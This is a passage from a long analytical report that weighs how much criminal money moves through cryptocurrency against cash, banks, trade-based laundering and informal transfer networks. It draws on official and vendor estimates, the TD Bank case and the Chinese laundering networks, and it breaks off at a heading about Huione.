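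HM Treasury gives several reasons for the rise, including larger volumes, more criminal use and better intelligence about what criminals were already doing. It also raised its rating for electronic money and payment companies, which don't inherently use blockchains, from medium to high. Officials found "limited evidence" that cryptocurrency had displaced other laundering methods and no indication that criminals were moving away from cash. They think cryptocurrency has mainly given criminals an additional method.

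Europol, the European Union's police agency, judged in *Cryptocurrencies: Tracing the Evolution of Criminal Finances* (2021) that the criminal sums in cryptocurrency were smaller than those in traditional finance. Its 2025 threat assessment reported that criminal use had spread beyond cybercrime into drug trafficking and migrant smuggling. That suggests more kinds of criminals use cryptocurrency, but doesn't show what share of their money they move that way.

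FATF's recent work concentrates on gaps in regulation. *Crypto's Dirty Money Problem* (Greytak and Burkhart, 2026) summarises FATF's warning that stablecoins are well suited to laundering, sanctions evasion and terrorist financing. Greytak and Burkhart write for Transparency International U.S., an anti-corruption group that wants stricter rules for the industry, so they have reason to stress the scale of the problem, but they call the vendors' totals "directional rather than definitive".

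### Where "2 to 5% of world GDP" comes from

UNODC also gives its 2–5% estimate in dollars, as $800 billion to $2 trillion a year. Those figures imply a world economy of $40 trillion, roughly its size in 2003. World GDP is now around $115 trillion, so 2–5% of it is $2.3 trillion to $5.75 trillion.

The percentages are even older. In a speech to FATF in February 1998, Michel Camdessus, then head of the International Monetary Fund, said that 2–5% of global GDP would probably be a "consensus range", but he presented no calculation to support it.

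UNODC's study *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows Resulting from Drug Trafficking and Other Transnational Organized Crimes* (2011) reviewed earlier research and estimated that about $1.6 trillion in criminal money, or 2.7% of world GDP, was available for laundering in 2009. This falls inside the 1998 range but only weakly confirms it, because the study relied on existing estimates of criminal income that were themselves doubtful. For drug trafficking and other transnational organised crime alone, the estimate was about 1% of GDP.

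In *Chasing Dirty Money* (2004), Peter Reuter and Edwin Truman criticised the two usual ways of estimating how much money criminals launder, which they thought gave a rough indication at best. Some researchers infer the size of the hidden economy from national statistics, for example by looking for more demand for banknotes than lawful trade can explain. This method can't separate a heroin dealer's takings from a builder's undeclared wages. Others estimate the income from each crime and assume that criminals launder some fraction of it. That income is hard to estimate even for drugs, because surveys miss many of the heaviest users, and there is far less evidence on bribery or embezzlement.

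Reuter returned to the subject in a 2013 chapter, in which he doubted that estimates of laundering were feasible or useful. FATF doesn't publish a figure for the global total.

The definition of criminal money can affect the estimated total as much as the method does. UNODC's 2011 study excluded tax evasion, but under British law money deliberately withheld from the tax authority becomes the proceeds of crime, and using it can be money laundering. Counting evaded tax would raise the total and probably reduce cryptocurrency's share of it.

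### Dividing one by the other

TRM Labs counted $158 billion for 2025. Subtracting the $93 billion for sanctioned entities leaves $65 billion, which is between 1.1% and 2.8% of the global estimate if we accept the 2–5% range for now.

| Criminal cryptocurrency, 2025 | Sum | Share if criminals launder 5% of world GDP | Share if they launder 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts, excluding all sanctioned entities | $65 billion | 1.1% | 2.8% |
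| On-chain laundering, as Chainalysis estimates it | $82 billion | 1.4% | 3.6% |
| Receipts, excluding only the A7A5 token | $86 billion | 1.5% | 3.7% |
| All illicit receipts | $158 billion | 2.7% | 6.9% |

Subtracting every sanctioned entity removes too much, because the sanctioned group includes the Prince Group network, a Cambodia-based criminal organisation, as well as Russian payment companies. The third row therefore subtracts only the $72 billion linked to the ruble-backed token A7A5, and the share rises by about a third.

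All four rows use the same doubtful denominator, and all four numerators come from companies that look for criminals in much the same way, so the fairly close results are weak evidence that the estimates are accurate.

The calculation also compares TRM's count of what criminals receive with a global estimate of what they launder. A drug dealer who takes $100 in stablecoins and pays a supplier $60 has received $100 but may have only $40 to launder, and TRM can count the $60 again when the supplier receives it. Chainalysis's figure for laundering is more comparable to the global estimate, although it has the usual gaps.

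More seriously, TRM's total omits money that criminals make in ordinary currency and later move into cryptocurrency. HM Treasury reports the NCA's view that criminals probably launder hundreds of millions of pounds a year through over-the-counter cryptocurrency brokers in the UK, equal to roughly 2–8% of the £12 billion in criminal cash. Some of these trades turn cryptocurrency into cash, so the share going from cash into cryptocurrency must be smaller. But if criminals elsewhere convert a roughly similar share of their money, the omitted amount could be larger than the $65 billion.

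TRM Labs estimates that Chinese-language escrow services and underground banking networks handled over $103 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, up from about $123 million in 2020. These networks serve scammers, hackers and sanctions evaders, so TRM had probably already counted part of the $103 billion when criminals first received it. It is unclear how much of the rest began as cash or bank deposits.

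Even with perfect data, the shares of different methods wouldn't have to add up to 100%. HM Treasury describes professional networks that accept cryptocurrency from cybercriminals and pay them in cash, some of which comes from drug sales. When drug cash is used, a single swap launders both the cybercriminal's cryptocurrency and the drug dealer's cash. It is unclear from the official comparisons whether such a swap should count as cryptocurrency laundering, cash laundering, or both.

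### How wrong could the ratio be?

The true sum is quite possibly five times $65 billion. TRM's figure for 2023 has roughly doubled since publication, and counting the missing fiat crime might double or triple the total again. Cryptocurrency's share would be 6–14% if the true sum is five times $65 billion, and 11–28% if it is ten times $65 billion.

In both cases, most criminal money still moves without cryptocurrency. Cryptocurrency would carry more than half only if several errors had all made its share look too small. For example, if TRM had found only a tenth of the criminal receipts, and the world total was 1% of GDP, the 2011 figure for transnational organised crime, the share would be 57%. Nobody can rule this out, but it would mean that investigators in the United States and Britain had badly misjudged what they were seeing.

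The claim that cryptocurrency carries only a trivial share of criminal money is much less certain. The 1% figure is an estimate, and the true share could be ten times higher. It could also be below 1% if the estimate includes double counting or if the world total of criminal money is larger than assumed.

Comparisons with a single method, such as cash, are also uncertain. After a fivefold upward correction, the British range for illicit cryptocurrency would run from about £6.7 billion, which is below the £12 billion in criminal cash, to £20 billion, which is well above it.

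The ratio also can't show whether cryptocurrency's share is growing. The 2–5% range hasn't changed since 1998, so the denominator rises only when the world economy does, regardless of how much money criminals launder. The numerator rises whenever a vendor identifies more addresses, even if criminals are using cryptocurrency no more than before. We have to rely on investigators' cases for evidence that criminals are switching from older methods to cryptocurrency, and in Britain those cases mostly show criminals using both.

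## Why do criminals still use cash and banks?

Most criminal money probably still moves without cryptocurrency because it starts and ends as ordinary currency. Street buyers of drugs usually pay in banknotes, and dealers want houses, cars and holidays, which sellers price in dollars or euros. Using cryptocurrency in between means converting the money twice, and each conversion costs something. Banks are also supposed to catch criminal cash when it arrives, but some check far less than the law requires, as TD Bank did for about ten years.

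### What cash offers, and what it weighs

Cash still suits face-to-face deals because it is immediate, widely accepted and fairly anonymous. If a drug dealer pays for dinner in cash, the evidence is mostly what people in the restaurant remember, whereas a bitcoin payment would stay on the public ledger.

Lawful use of cash helps criminals hide theirs. The average American makes about seven cash payments a month, according to Federal Reserve figures cited by the U.S. Treasury, and the number has held steady since falling early in the pandemic. A grocery shop that deposits a bag of notes every evening therefore looks normal.

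Cash is heavy and bulky in large sums. An American banknote of any denomination weighs about one gram and takes up a little over one cubic centimetre.

| Sum | In $100 notes | In $20 notes |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10 kg, 11 litres | 50 kg, 57 litres |
| $100 million | 1 tonne, 1.1 cubic metres | 5 tonnes, 5.7 cubic metres |

One person can carry $1 million in $100 notes in a small suitcase. For $100 million, a gang needs a van, or several if the notes are small, as they tend to be in drug takings.

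Criminals need people to move cash. The U.S. Treasury describes networks of couriers who drive or fly around the country to collect money and bring it to one place in a city or region. Police can arrest a courier, other criminals can rob him, or he can steal the money, and the gang can't report the theft.

Carrying cash across a border adds another risk, because hiding more than $10,000 to evade the American reporting rule is a crime even if the money was earned legally. Four flight attendants dealt with this risk by taking drug money through the airport security lane for airline crew and handing it over in the Dominican Republic. They pleaded guilty to running an unlicensed money transmission business. According to the complaint against them, the total was about $8 million, which would weigh 80 kg in hundred-dollar bills or 400 kg in twenties.

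FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, warned in 2025 that criminal groups smuggle cash into Mexico and then return some of it to the United States by armoured car, declared as the revenue of Mexican businesses. This gives the cash an apparently legitimate source when it reaches an American bank.

*Money talks money laundering choices of organized crime offenders* (Kruisbergen, Leukfeldt and colleagues, 2019) cites a calculation by Soudijn and Reuter that smuggling cash cost cocaine traders 10–17% of the sum they moved. On $1 million, that is $100,000 to $170,000.

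### How criminal cash enters banks

A bank knows the name on an account but often can't tell whose money is in it. The usual ways of getting criminal cash into banks all exploit this, and the U.S. Treasury found criminals using every one of them in 2024 and 2025.

A funnel account is a bank account, often in someone else's name, into which several people deposit cash, often in different places. Each deposit can look ordinary at the branch that takes it. The pattern appears only when someone examines the whole account, and by then the money is usually gone.

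Owners of cash-heavy businesses can mix criminal money with their legal takings. One Florida man, who owned a grocery shop and a restaurant among other businesses, advertised his laundering services in several states and countries. He explained them to undercover agents, and a court sent him to prison in 2025.

A shell company has no premises and few or no staff. Most American shell companies are legitimate, but launderers can use one to hide the owner and pass off a transfer as a business payment. Couriers for one network collected drug cash around the United States and deposited it in shell company accounts. Six members of the network pleaded guilty after laundering more than $92 million.

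Money mules receive or move funds on someone else's behalf. Some believe they are helping a romantic partner or doing a real job, while others knowingly take part and negotiate their fees. Criminals also bribe bank staff. One TD Bank employee pleaded guilty in 2025 to taking bribes to open more than 100 accounts fraudulently.

### Ten years at TD Bank

In October 2024, TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States and a subsidiary of Canada's Toronto-Dominion, became the first American bank to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money. The Justice Department dates the bank's failures to guard against money laundering from January 2014 to October 2023 (IRS, *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*, 2024), and FinCEN dates them from 2012 to May 2024 (*Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty*, 2024). The bank admitted the facts in its plea agreements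 but neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's other allegations.

The underlying problem was the budget. Senior executives enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm", which meant spending was not to rise from year to year, even as profits and risks grew. FinCEN found that the bank knowingly spent an order of magnitude less than its peers on preventing laundering. The officials in charge sometimes listed staying within the flat budget as an accomplishment in their annual self-assessments.

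TD's software for flagging suspicious payments left out most cheques and nearly all domestic electronic transfers between banks. From January 2018 to April 2024, 92% of the bank's transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored. In 2011, managers "paused" an alert for large cash deposits into business accounts, and it stayed off for at least a decade. In 2013, they switched off two alerts for funnel accounts, also as a temporary measure. Staff later asked for one of the two back, but nobody was willing to restore it.

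Staff couldn't keep up with the alerts that remained, and more than 70,000 were waiting for review in 2018. Even after investigators decided that an account should be closed, it could stay open for months, partly because a single employee reviewed all requests to close retail accounts until about the summer of 2019. Customers whose accounts were waiting to be closed received more than $5 billion between 2018 and 2021.

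Three laundering networks moved over $670 million through TD Bank. The largest belonged to Da Ying Sze, whose associates deposited cash at about 100 branches into accounts held by shell companies and other people. Sze laundered an estimated $650 million through TD and other institutions. More than $470 million of that went through TD, according to the IRS release, while FinCEN's figure is more than $400 million.

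The network was easy to notice. One customer linked to Sze, supposedly a clothing company, put through between $8 million and $20 million in cash each quarter in 2020, when many cash-heavy businesses were losing sales to the pandemic. An analyst highlighted it in a report to the bank's compliance officer, who responded only by asking to receive the report quarterly instead of monthly. Branch staff raised concerns too, but a manager told them to stop reporting the same people for six months because investigators were already looking at them. Some employees took this to mean the deposits were acceptable. In one of the laundering schemes, according to Fortune (2024), a TD manager wrote to another: "You guys really need to shut this down LOL."

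Sze also gave bank employees at least $57,000 in gift cards, or about 12 cents for every $1,000 of the $470 million he laundered. Staff left his name off more than 100 of the reports that banks must file on cash transactions above $10,000. At least once, Sze showed them a photograph of the absent account holder's identification on his phone, and they accepted it.

A jewellery business moved nearly $120 million through shell company accounts in two years before TD reported it. Other launderers deposited money in the United States and withdrew it from cash machines in Colombia. Five TD employees helped them by issuing dozens of cards. The Justice Department says these employees helped launder about $39 million. Subtracting the other two schemes from the $670 million leaves roughly $80 million, so the Colombian operation was probably about twice as large as the part involving the five employees.

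The Justice Department took $1.89 billion from TD in fines and forfeiture. FinCEN added $1.3 billion, its largest penalty ever against a bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) imposed a further $450 million, and the Federal Reserve $123.5 million. These amounts add up to about $3.76 billion, but the agencies credited some of them against others, which brought the total to about $3.1 billion (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). TD also received five years' probation and outside monitors, and the OCC (2024) restricted its growth.

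That is more than four times what the three networks moved, and about 16 months of profit for TD's American business at its 2023 rate. The bank paid it, though, not the launderers. Prosecutors have charged more than two dozen people over the schemes, and Sze pleaded guilty in 2022. But for several years before that, his network must have had very little risk of losing money at TD. The names in bank records help investigators only if they are real and somebody looks at them.

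### Are banks worse than cryptocurrency?

Bank scandals involve far more money than most crypto scandals, as defenders of cryptocurrency often point out, but the size of a scandal depends heavily on the size of the institution.

Silvergate, a much smaller Californian bank, is a useful comparison. It served companies that traded cryptocurrency, and in 2017 it launched an internal network that let them send dollars to one another almost instantly. The Federal Reserve found that Silvergate hadn't monitored these transfers properly and fined it $43 million. Together with California's regulator, the authorities imposed $63 million in penalties, about a fiftieth of TD's total. It would be absurd to conclude that Silvergate was fifty times as careful. It is also hard to say whose scandal this was, since the dollars were in a bank and the customers were crypto companies. (Silvergate closed voluntarily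 and repaid its depositors.)

A fair comparison of TD and cryptocurrency uses the illicit share of the money moved through each. If the 92% of TD's volume that went unmonitored is a share of value, the bank handled about $19.9 trillion in a little over six years. The three networks' $670 million was 0.003% of that, or about $3 in every $100,000. TRM Labs put cryptocurrency's illicit share in 2025 at 1.2%, or $1,200 in every $100,000. On these numbers, cryptocurrency's illicit share looks more than 350 times that of TD, one of the worst-run banks in American history.

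That comparison is as misleading as the one based on totals. TRM searches whole blockchains for every criminal it can identify, whereas the $670 million covers only three networks that prosecutors happened to trace through a bank that wasn't checking most of its payments. Adding the $5 billion that went to customers whose accounts were awaiting closure, not all of it criminal, would raise the rate to just under 0.03%, but nobody knows what a proper search would have found. The denominators also differ. A bank's volume may include wages, bills and transfers between a customer's own accounts, while the analytics companies try to exclude the crypto equivalent of such transfers from their totals.

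According to the U.S. Treasury, about 1% of banks face enforcement action over their money-laundering controls each year. That figure includes only the banks that regulators catch and punish, and it counts a small bank the same as a national one. There is no matching figure for crypto exchanges, although two large ones pleaded guilty in early 2025. OKX agreed to pay more than $500 million, and KuCoin agreed to pay nearly $300 million.

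The criminal share of cash payments is unknown because nobody records how much cash changes hands or how much of it is criminal. Banks and cash probably carry more criminal money in total than cryptocurrency, but they also carry far more legal money. Nobody knows whether a dollar in a bank is more or less likely to be criminal than a dollar on a blockchain.

### What criminals choose

Michele Riccardi and Peter Reuter observe in *The Varieties of Money Laundering and the Determinants of Offender Choices* that journalists and politicians stress the variety and sophistication of the methods used to launder money for corrupt officials and white-collar offenders. Police files on organised crime contain many simpler methods.

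Kruisbergen and colleagues read the files of 30 large Dutch investigations, which included wiretaps, interrogations and seized accounts. They found no use of cryptocurrency in the 23 cases of traditional crime, mostly drug trafficking that didn't depend on the internet. Some offenders had elaborate arrangements, such as fake salaries or loans to themselves, but many just hid their cash, carried it abroad or spent it. One suspect paid €20,000 in notes to rent a house and over €20,000 for a Mercedes.

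The other seven cases involved online crime or other uses of technology, and bitcoin appeared in some of them. But even the criminals who began with digital money wanted cash. Online drug sellers exchanged at least part of their bitcoin for cash. A gang that used malicious software to steal from bank accounts bought bitcoin but also used money mules to withdraw cash, and police seized more than €300,000 in banknotes in that case. The phishing gang, which tricked people into revealing their banking details, didn't use cryptocurrency.

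The researchers suggest that traditional criminals may not have understood cryptocurrency, may have feared its drawbacks, or may have seen no reason to change methods that worked. They also accept that the police may have missed some use of it. The cases weren't a random sample, since they cover only groups that the Dutch police chose to pursue and managed to catch. Even in a random sample, finding no cryptocurrency in 23 cases would be consistent with a true rate of about 12%. The researchers selected the cases in 2014 and 2015, when stablecoins barely existed, so the cases are much better evidence about that period than about today.

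Prices help to explain what they found. These come from different crimes and countries, so they are only a rough guide.

| Service | Price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling cash for cocaine traders | 10–17% | Kruisbergen and colleagues |
| Wiring drug money to Mexico through a complicit money-transfer business | 10% | U.S. Treasury |
| Receiving and forwarding fraud victims' money | Usually 20% or more | U.S. Treasury |
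| Swapping bitcoin for cash in the Netherlands | 7% | Kruisbergen and colleagues |

Suppose a dealer has $1 million in cash and wants it as cash in another country. If he pays 7% to convert it to cryptocurrency and 7% to convert it back, he keeps $1,000,000 × 0.93 × 0.93, or $864,900. He loses 13.5%, which is about the middle of the range of what smuggling the cash would cost. If he wants to spend the money at home, he doesn't need to convert or smuggle it, and paying 13.5% to convert it both ways would bring him little benefit.

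The example assumes that swapping cash for cryptocurrency costs the same as swapping it back, which may be wrong. The result also depends heavily on the price of each swap. At 3% per swap, the dealer would lose only 5.9%, and cryptocurrency would be clearly cheaper than the courier for money that had to cross a border. Some drug traffickers seem to have reached that conclusion. In 2024 American prosecutors charged nine money mules with collecting drug cash around the United States and exchanging it for cryptocurrency, which others allegedly turned back into cash in Mexico or Colombia for the cartels. If the charges are right, the traffickers used cryptocurrency to move money across the border but still relied on cash on both sides.

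Criminals also use the contacts and businesses they already have. Nazzari (2023) studied 348 Italian laundering investigations from 2016 to 2022 for a doctoral dissertation and found that Italian mafias launder mainly by infiltrating the legal economy, while foreign crime groups prefer schemes outside the traditional financial system. Price alone is unlikely to explain this difference, since both groups operated in the same country in the same years. A mafia that already controls building firms or restaurants can pass money through them at little extra cost, while a group without such firms has to find someone else to move its money.

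The last reason is what criminals buy. Dutch offenders, including those who committed crimes online, put their savings mainly into homes, other property and small companies, usually close to where they lived or came from. They paid for everyday luxuries in cash, using car dealers, landlords and travel agents who accepted large sums without asking many questions. But house sellers usually want a bank transfer, so a criminal who wants to own a house generally needs money in a bank, whether it started as notes or as bitcoin.

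## How do trade-based laundering and informal transfers compare?

A drug dealer who has cash in one country and owes money in another has options besides carrying the cash or using a bank. Trade-based laundering hides a transfer in the price of goods. In informal value transfer, brokers make a separate payment in each country and settle with each other later. Both methods are much older than cryptocurrency and can be much cheaper than smuggling cash. Cryptocurrency therefore gives criminals an advantage only if it works better than these methods as well as smuggling.

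### An invoice with the wrong price

FinCEN (2025), in an advisory to American financial institutions, describes trade-based laundering as using trade to move value and make criminal proceeds look legitimate. The textbook example is an over-priced invoice. Suppose a company in country A buys machine parts worth $100,000 from a company in country B, and the same people secretly control both. The seller invoices $150,000 and the buyer pays by bank transfer. The parts are real and the payment matches the invoice, but an extra $50,000 has moved from A to B.

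An invoice that is too low moves value the other way. If the seller charges $60,000 for parts that the buyer can resell for $100,000, then $40,000 has moved from B to A.

False invoice prices can increase duty and tax. If A charges a 5% import duty, the extra $50,000 on the invoice adds $2,500 to the bill. The seller also reports $50,000 more profit and, at a tax rate of 20%, would owe another $10,000. Together, the duty and tax equal 25% of the value moved, but the buyer's taxable profit also falls, which could offset most or all of this cost. At these invented rates, f, the share lost to fees, could be anything from about zero to 25%.

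The main strength of trade-based laundering is that it can hide large sums, because lawful trade is enormous and customs officers seldom know the right price of a particular machine part. But the launderer needs goods, a company in each country and someone trustworthy to run the foreign one. Shipping can take weeks, and customs offices in both countries keep the paperwork. Paying an over-priced invoice also requires money that is already in a bank, so it doesn't help a dealer who is still holding cash.

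Some launderers use the goods themselves to carry the value. According to FinCEN's *Chinese Money Laundering Networks*, an analysis that accompanied the advisory, they buy phones, watches and designer bags in the United States with criminal money and resell them abroad. One institution told FinCEN about a suspected scheme in which thousands of people bought electronics and gift cards for a group of companies. They made more than seven million credit card charges worth over $6 billion between 2019 and 2024. That is roughly $860 a charge, about the price of a phone, so a single purchase would hardly have stood out. (This was the institution's suspicion, which is a long way from a conviction.)

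### Two brokers and a debt

Hawala, the best-known informal value transfer system, works by offsetting debts. Suppose a worker in Dubai gives a broker $1,000 for her mother in Karachi. The broker calls a partner there, who pays the mother the equivalent in rupees that afternoon. The Dubai broker now owes the Karachi broker $1,000.

The next day a merchant in Karachi wants to pay a supplier in Dubai $900. He gives the Karachi broker rupees, and the Dubai broker pays the supplier out of the worker's $1,000. Leaving fees aside, the brokers have paid out $1,900, no money has crossed the border, and the debt between them is down to $100.

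FinCEN stresses that informal transfer systems aren't inherently illicit, since many people use them to send money home. Criminals like them for some of the same reasons migrants do. The payment arrives quickly, and no bank sends money abroad. The only record may be in the brokers' books, so police who find one broker's book still have to find the other broker.

But the arrangement depends on trust. The customer has only a promise, the brokers are lending to one another, and none of them can sue over an illegal debt. The flows in each direction also have to roughly balance. If a hundred workers each send $1,000 from Dubai and nobody sends anything back, the Dubai broker ends up with $100,000 and the Karachi broker runs out of rupees. They then have to settle another way, perhaps by courier, by bank transfer or, as in trade-based laundering, by shipping goods at a false price.

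### How large are they?

There seems to be no reliable global total for either trade-based laundering or informal transfers. Researchers can look for trade-based laundering by comparing the exports one country records with the imports its partner records, but freight costs, delays and honest mistakes also create gaps between the two. Conspirators who declare the same false price in both countries leave no gap. Informal brokers keep their books private, and much of what they record is lawful.

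Britain's official estimate of trade-based laundering, over £10 billion a year, covers only one country. The American data are narrower still. In the reports FinCEN examined, banks and other companies used the term "trade-based money laundering" 512 times in five years, in connection with about $9.7 billion, but FinCEN also found signs of the same activity in reports that didn't use the term.

Keyword counts vary widely depending on the keyword. Only 18 reports, covering $9.6 million, contained the word "daigou", the Chinese term for buying goods abroad on somebody else's behalf. "Credit card" appeared in 16,799 reports covering about $19 billion. People often pay for daigou goods by credit card, but they also use credit cards for many other purchases, so the true figure for suspicious daigou trade could be almost anywhere between the two totals.

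### Why Chinese networks charge so little

The U.S. Treasury says Chinese money laundering networks have become the dominant professional launderers for drug traffickers and other organised crime groups worldwide over the past decade. They are loose groups of brokers, couriers and money mules, and FinCEN says they rely on personal trust more than hierarchy. Some of the students and migrants they recruit don't understand that the work is illegal.

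Rules in two countries helped create the business. China limits its citizens to converting about $50,000 a year, so a family that wants to buy a $1 million house abroad needs twenty annual allowances. Mexico has restricted deposits of dollar notes since 2010, generally to $4,000 a month for an individual and $14,000 for a business in a border or tourist area. At the $14,000 limit, depositing $1 million would take almost six years. These rules leave cartels with dollars they can't easily deposit in Mexico and some Chinese savers with renminbi they can't easily take abroad.

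The networks match cartels that have dollars with Chinese buyers who want them, in what American investigators call mirror transactions. Suppose, with invented fees, that a cartel gives a broker $100,000 in cash in the United States, and the broker's partner pays the cartel $99,000 worth of pesos in Mexico. A Chinese buyer pays $110,000 worth of renminbi into an account in China and receives the $100,000 in the United States. The network sells the renminbi for pesos to importers in Mexico who owe money to Chinese suppliers, and the cycle can start again.

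In this example, the network earns $11,000 before expenses, $10,000 of it from the Chinese buyer. It could charge the cartel nothing and still earn that $10,000. FinCEN and the Treasury both say the fees are low because the networks make most of their revenue from selling the dollars.

The cartels' discount therefore depends on a Chinese policy unrelated to drugs. If China lifted the limit, many of the buyers would presumably use a bank, and the networks would have to charge the cartels more. Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, called the networks' rapid growth "an unforeseen consequence" of the controls in a Chainalysis chapter republished by Asia Times.

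### What $312 billion in suspicious reports means

FinCEN analysed 137,153 reports that financial institutions had filed between 2020 and 2024 about suspected Chinese network activity. The reports covered about $312 billion, or $62 billion a year. Banks and credit unions reported $246 billion of that, money services businesses more than $42 billion, and casinos, insurers and others the remaining $24 billion or so. Reports involving property transactions covered $53.7 billion.

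FinCEN warns that these sums can include attempted payments, lawful payments, transfers in both directions and the same continuing activity reported more than once, so they are not an estimate of money laundered. FinCEN chose the reports by searching for people with Chinese passports and for certain keywords. It removed false positives, but some lawful customers probably remain, and the search would miss networks that used people of other nationalities.

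One case illustrates how much reported totals may be inflated. Institutions filed 34 reports about a Chinese student and his company, covering more than $168 million. FinCEN separately found that he had deposited more than $5.5 million in cash over two years, about a thirtieth of the reported total. Some of the other money may well have been criminal too, but we can't tell how much from that total.

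Reports that mention cash deposits total just over $33 billion in five years. That figure is probably a better guide to how much drug cash might have entered banks through these networks, though it also includes lawful money and leaves out everything the banks failed to notice. The median report covered about $86,000 and the average was $2.3 million, so a small number of very large reports must make up most of the total.

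In the months after the August 2025 advisory, institutions filed more than 500 further reports with FinCEN, covering about $7.1 billion in transactions. The transactions went back to December 2018, so the reports don't show a sudden rise.

### What launderers charge

The fees launderers charge are useful evidence because launderers know their own risks better than outsiders do. American prosecutors put the Chinese networks' fee at 0.5–2%, compared with 5–10% or more for traditional launderers, in an indictment quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The case was still open when the firm wrote about it, and prosecutors have some reason to make the networks sound formidable. But the low fees are consistent with how FinCEN and the Treasury describe the business.

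| Service | Price | Left from $1 million | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese network, drug cash | 0.5–2% | $980,000–995,000 | Paul, Weiss |
| Traditional launderers, drug cash | 5–10% or more | Up to $950,000 | Paul, Weiss |
| Smuggling cash for cocaine traders | 10–17% | $830,000–900,000 | Kruisbergen and colleagues |
| Swapping bitcoin for cash in the Netherlands | 7% | $930,000 | Kruisbergen and colleagues |
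| Selling stolen cryptocurrency at a discount | Sometimes 10–20% | $800,000–900,000 | Asia Times |
| Collecting extortion payments and converting them to bitcoin | About 20% | About $800,000 | U.S. Treasury |

Swapping cash for cryptocurrency and back at the Dutch price costs about as much as smuggling the notes, and much more than the 2% a Chinese network charges. Even at 3% a swap, a dealer would lose 5.9% over the two swaps. For a cartel that can use one of these networks, swapping the cash itself would therefore be a disadvantage unless it greatly lowered the risk of seizure.

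The fees aren't directly comparable, though, because the cartel's 2% covers only a small part of the cost of moving the money, and the Chinese buyer pays most of it. In the invented example, the two sides together paid 11%, which is close to what the older methods cost. The networks may be no more efficient than traditional launderers, and may charge cartels less only because they are better at finding someone else to pay.

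The 20% comes from a case in which Nigerian criminals extorted money from boys and young men in the United States. According to the indictment, five Americans received the payments through apps such as Cash App and Zelle, kept about a fifth, and sent the rest on as bitcoin to an intermediary in Nigeria, who took another cut. All five pleaded guilty. Most of their fee was probably for receiving victims' money in accounts that investigators could link to them, rather than for converting it to bitcoin.

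The discount on stolen cryptocurrency is the most direct evidence about risk. Chainalysis describes vendors who sell openly criminal coins, known as "Black U", sometimes for 10–20% less than the standard rate. Suppose a buyer pays $85 for $100 of stablecoins. If he expects to lose more than 15% of such purchases to freezing and seizure, he shouldn't buy. A discount of 10–20% therefore suggests that buyers put s, the expected share lost, at no more than 10–20%, and probably less, since they also want a profit. (Some of the advertisements may themselves be scams, in which case their prices reveal very little.)

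Other brokers charge *more* than the market rate for coins they advertise as clean, or "White U". The price of a token nominally worth a dollar thus depends on where it has been. A shopkeeper accepts a $20 note at face value even if a drug dealer once owned it. The public ledger therefore costs criminals money in a way that cash doesn't, even when nobody seizes anything.

### Brokers who settle in stablecoins

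Informal brokers have always had trouble settling their debts to each other when money flows mostly one way, and stablecoins solve this problem. If every customer in Dubai is sending money to Karachi, the Dubai broker can pay his Karachi partner $100,000 in stablecoins within minutes instead of waiting for somebody to send money back. Neither broker has to lend for long, so they need less trust and less capital.

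FinCEN lists cryptocurrency as an alternative way for Chinese networks to carry out mirror transactions with the cartels. The U.S. Treasury says the networks are increasingly exchanging dollars for stablecoins, partly because large transfers between accounts inside China can attract officials looking for capital flight.

Over-the-counter brokers link the old and new systems, since they serve both hackers with stablecoins to sell and drug gangs with cash. According to TRM Labs, police in Spain broke up a service that accepted large volumes of banknotes, mainly from Russian-speaking and Asian organised crime groups, and delivered stablecoins in return. North Korean hackers also rely on such brokers, who take the stolen coins and settle outside the blockchain. An investigator can follow the coins to the broker, but the ledger won't record the cash or bank transfer given in exchange.

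Strangers find it harder to establish trust than to arrange payment. In East and Southeast Asia, "guarantee" marketplaces on the messaging service Telegram now provide much of that trust. They hold one side's money in escrow until the other side delivers, settle disputes, and let customers leave ratings. A launderer who has no relatives abroad to rely on can use a marketplace instead.

### Sixteen billion or a hundred and three?

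Chainalysis estimates, according to Asia Times, that Chinese-language laundering networks received $16.1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025 through more than 1,799 active wallets. TRM Labs' figure for Chinese-language escrow and underground banking is over $103 billion, more than six times as large. The companies were counting different things, though a Senate Banking Committee advisory on digital assets presents their figures as similar findings about the same networks.

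Chainalysis counts six kinds of service:

- people who rent out their bank or exchange accounts to receive money
- organised groups of money mules
- informal over-the-counter brokers
- sellers of openly tainted coins
- gambling services
- services that mix or swap coins

It excludes the guarantee marketplaces because they advertise launderers and hold deposits but don't control the laundering. TRM includes them, and they are very large.

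TRM Labs gives figures for four hubs: $73.0 billion for Huione Pay, the payments arm of Cambodia's Huione Group; $7.3 billion for the marketplace Haowang; $5.9 billion for Xinbi; and $3.0 billion for Tudou. Subtracting all four from $103 billion leaves about $14 billion, which is close to Chainalysis's total. The hubs may therefore explain the whole gap, but the match alone doesn't establish that.

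But the $73.0 billion can't be for 2025 alone if TRM's monthly figures are right. TRM says Huione Pay's incoming volume peaked at $4.7 billion in July 2025 and fell to about $0.8 billion in November and $0.1 billion in December. Even if every month from January to October had equalled the peak, the year's total would have been only $47.9 billion. TRM also says in the same publication that Huione Group received over $39.6 billion in 2025, which fits the monthly figures. The $73.0 billion very probably covers 2024 and 2025 together.

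Subtracting the $39.6 billion instead, along with the full amounts for the other three hubs, leaves at least $47 billion, roughly three times Chainalysis's figure. The guarantee marketplaces and Huione therefore explain up to about two thirds of the gap. The rest may come from underground banks that TRM has identified but Chainalysis has either not identified or classified differently. Chainalysis calls its figure a lower bound because it covers only services the company has identified.

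Some of the $103 billion may also be the same money counted more than once. If a marketplace pays a customer's $100 escrow deposit to a launderer, and he deposits it again as security for his next deal, the marketplace has taken in $200. The $16.1 billion is the better estimate of what identified launderers handled, while the $103 billion is closer to the turnover of the marketplaces they use. Adding the two would count some of the money twice.

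Press reports have also overstated the networks' share of criminal cryptocurrency. The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto* puts it at an estimated 20% of all illicit cryptocurrency funds, but Chainalysis's 20% is a share of the $82 billion it believes criminals laundered on-chain. The networks' $16.1 billion is about 10% of the $154 billion that Chainalysis says illicit addresses received in 2025.

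### What happened to Huione

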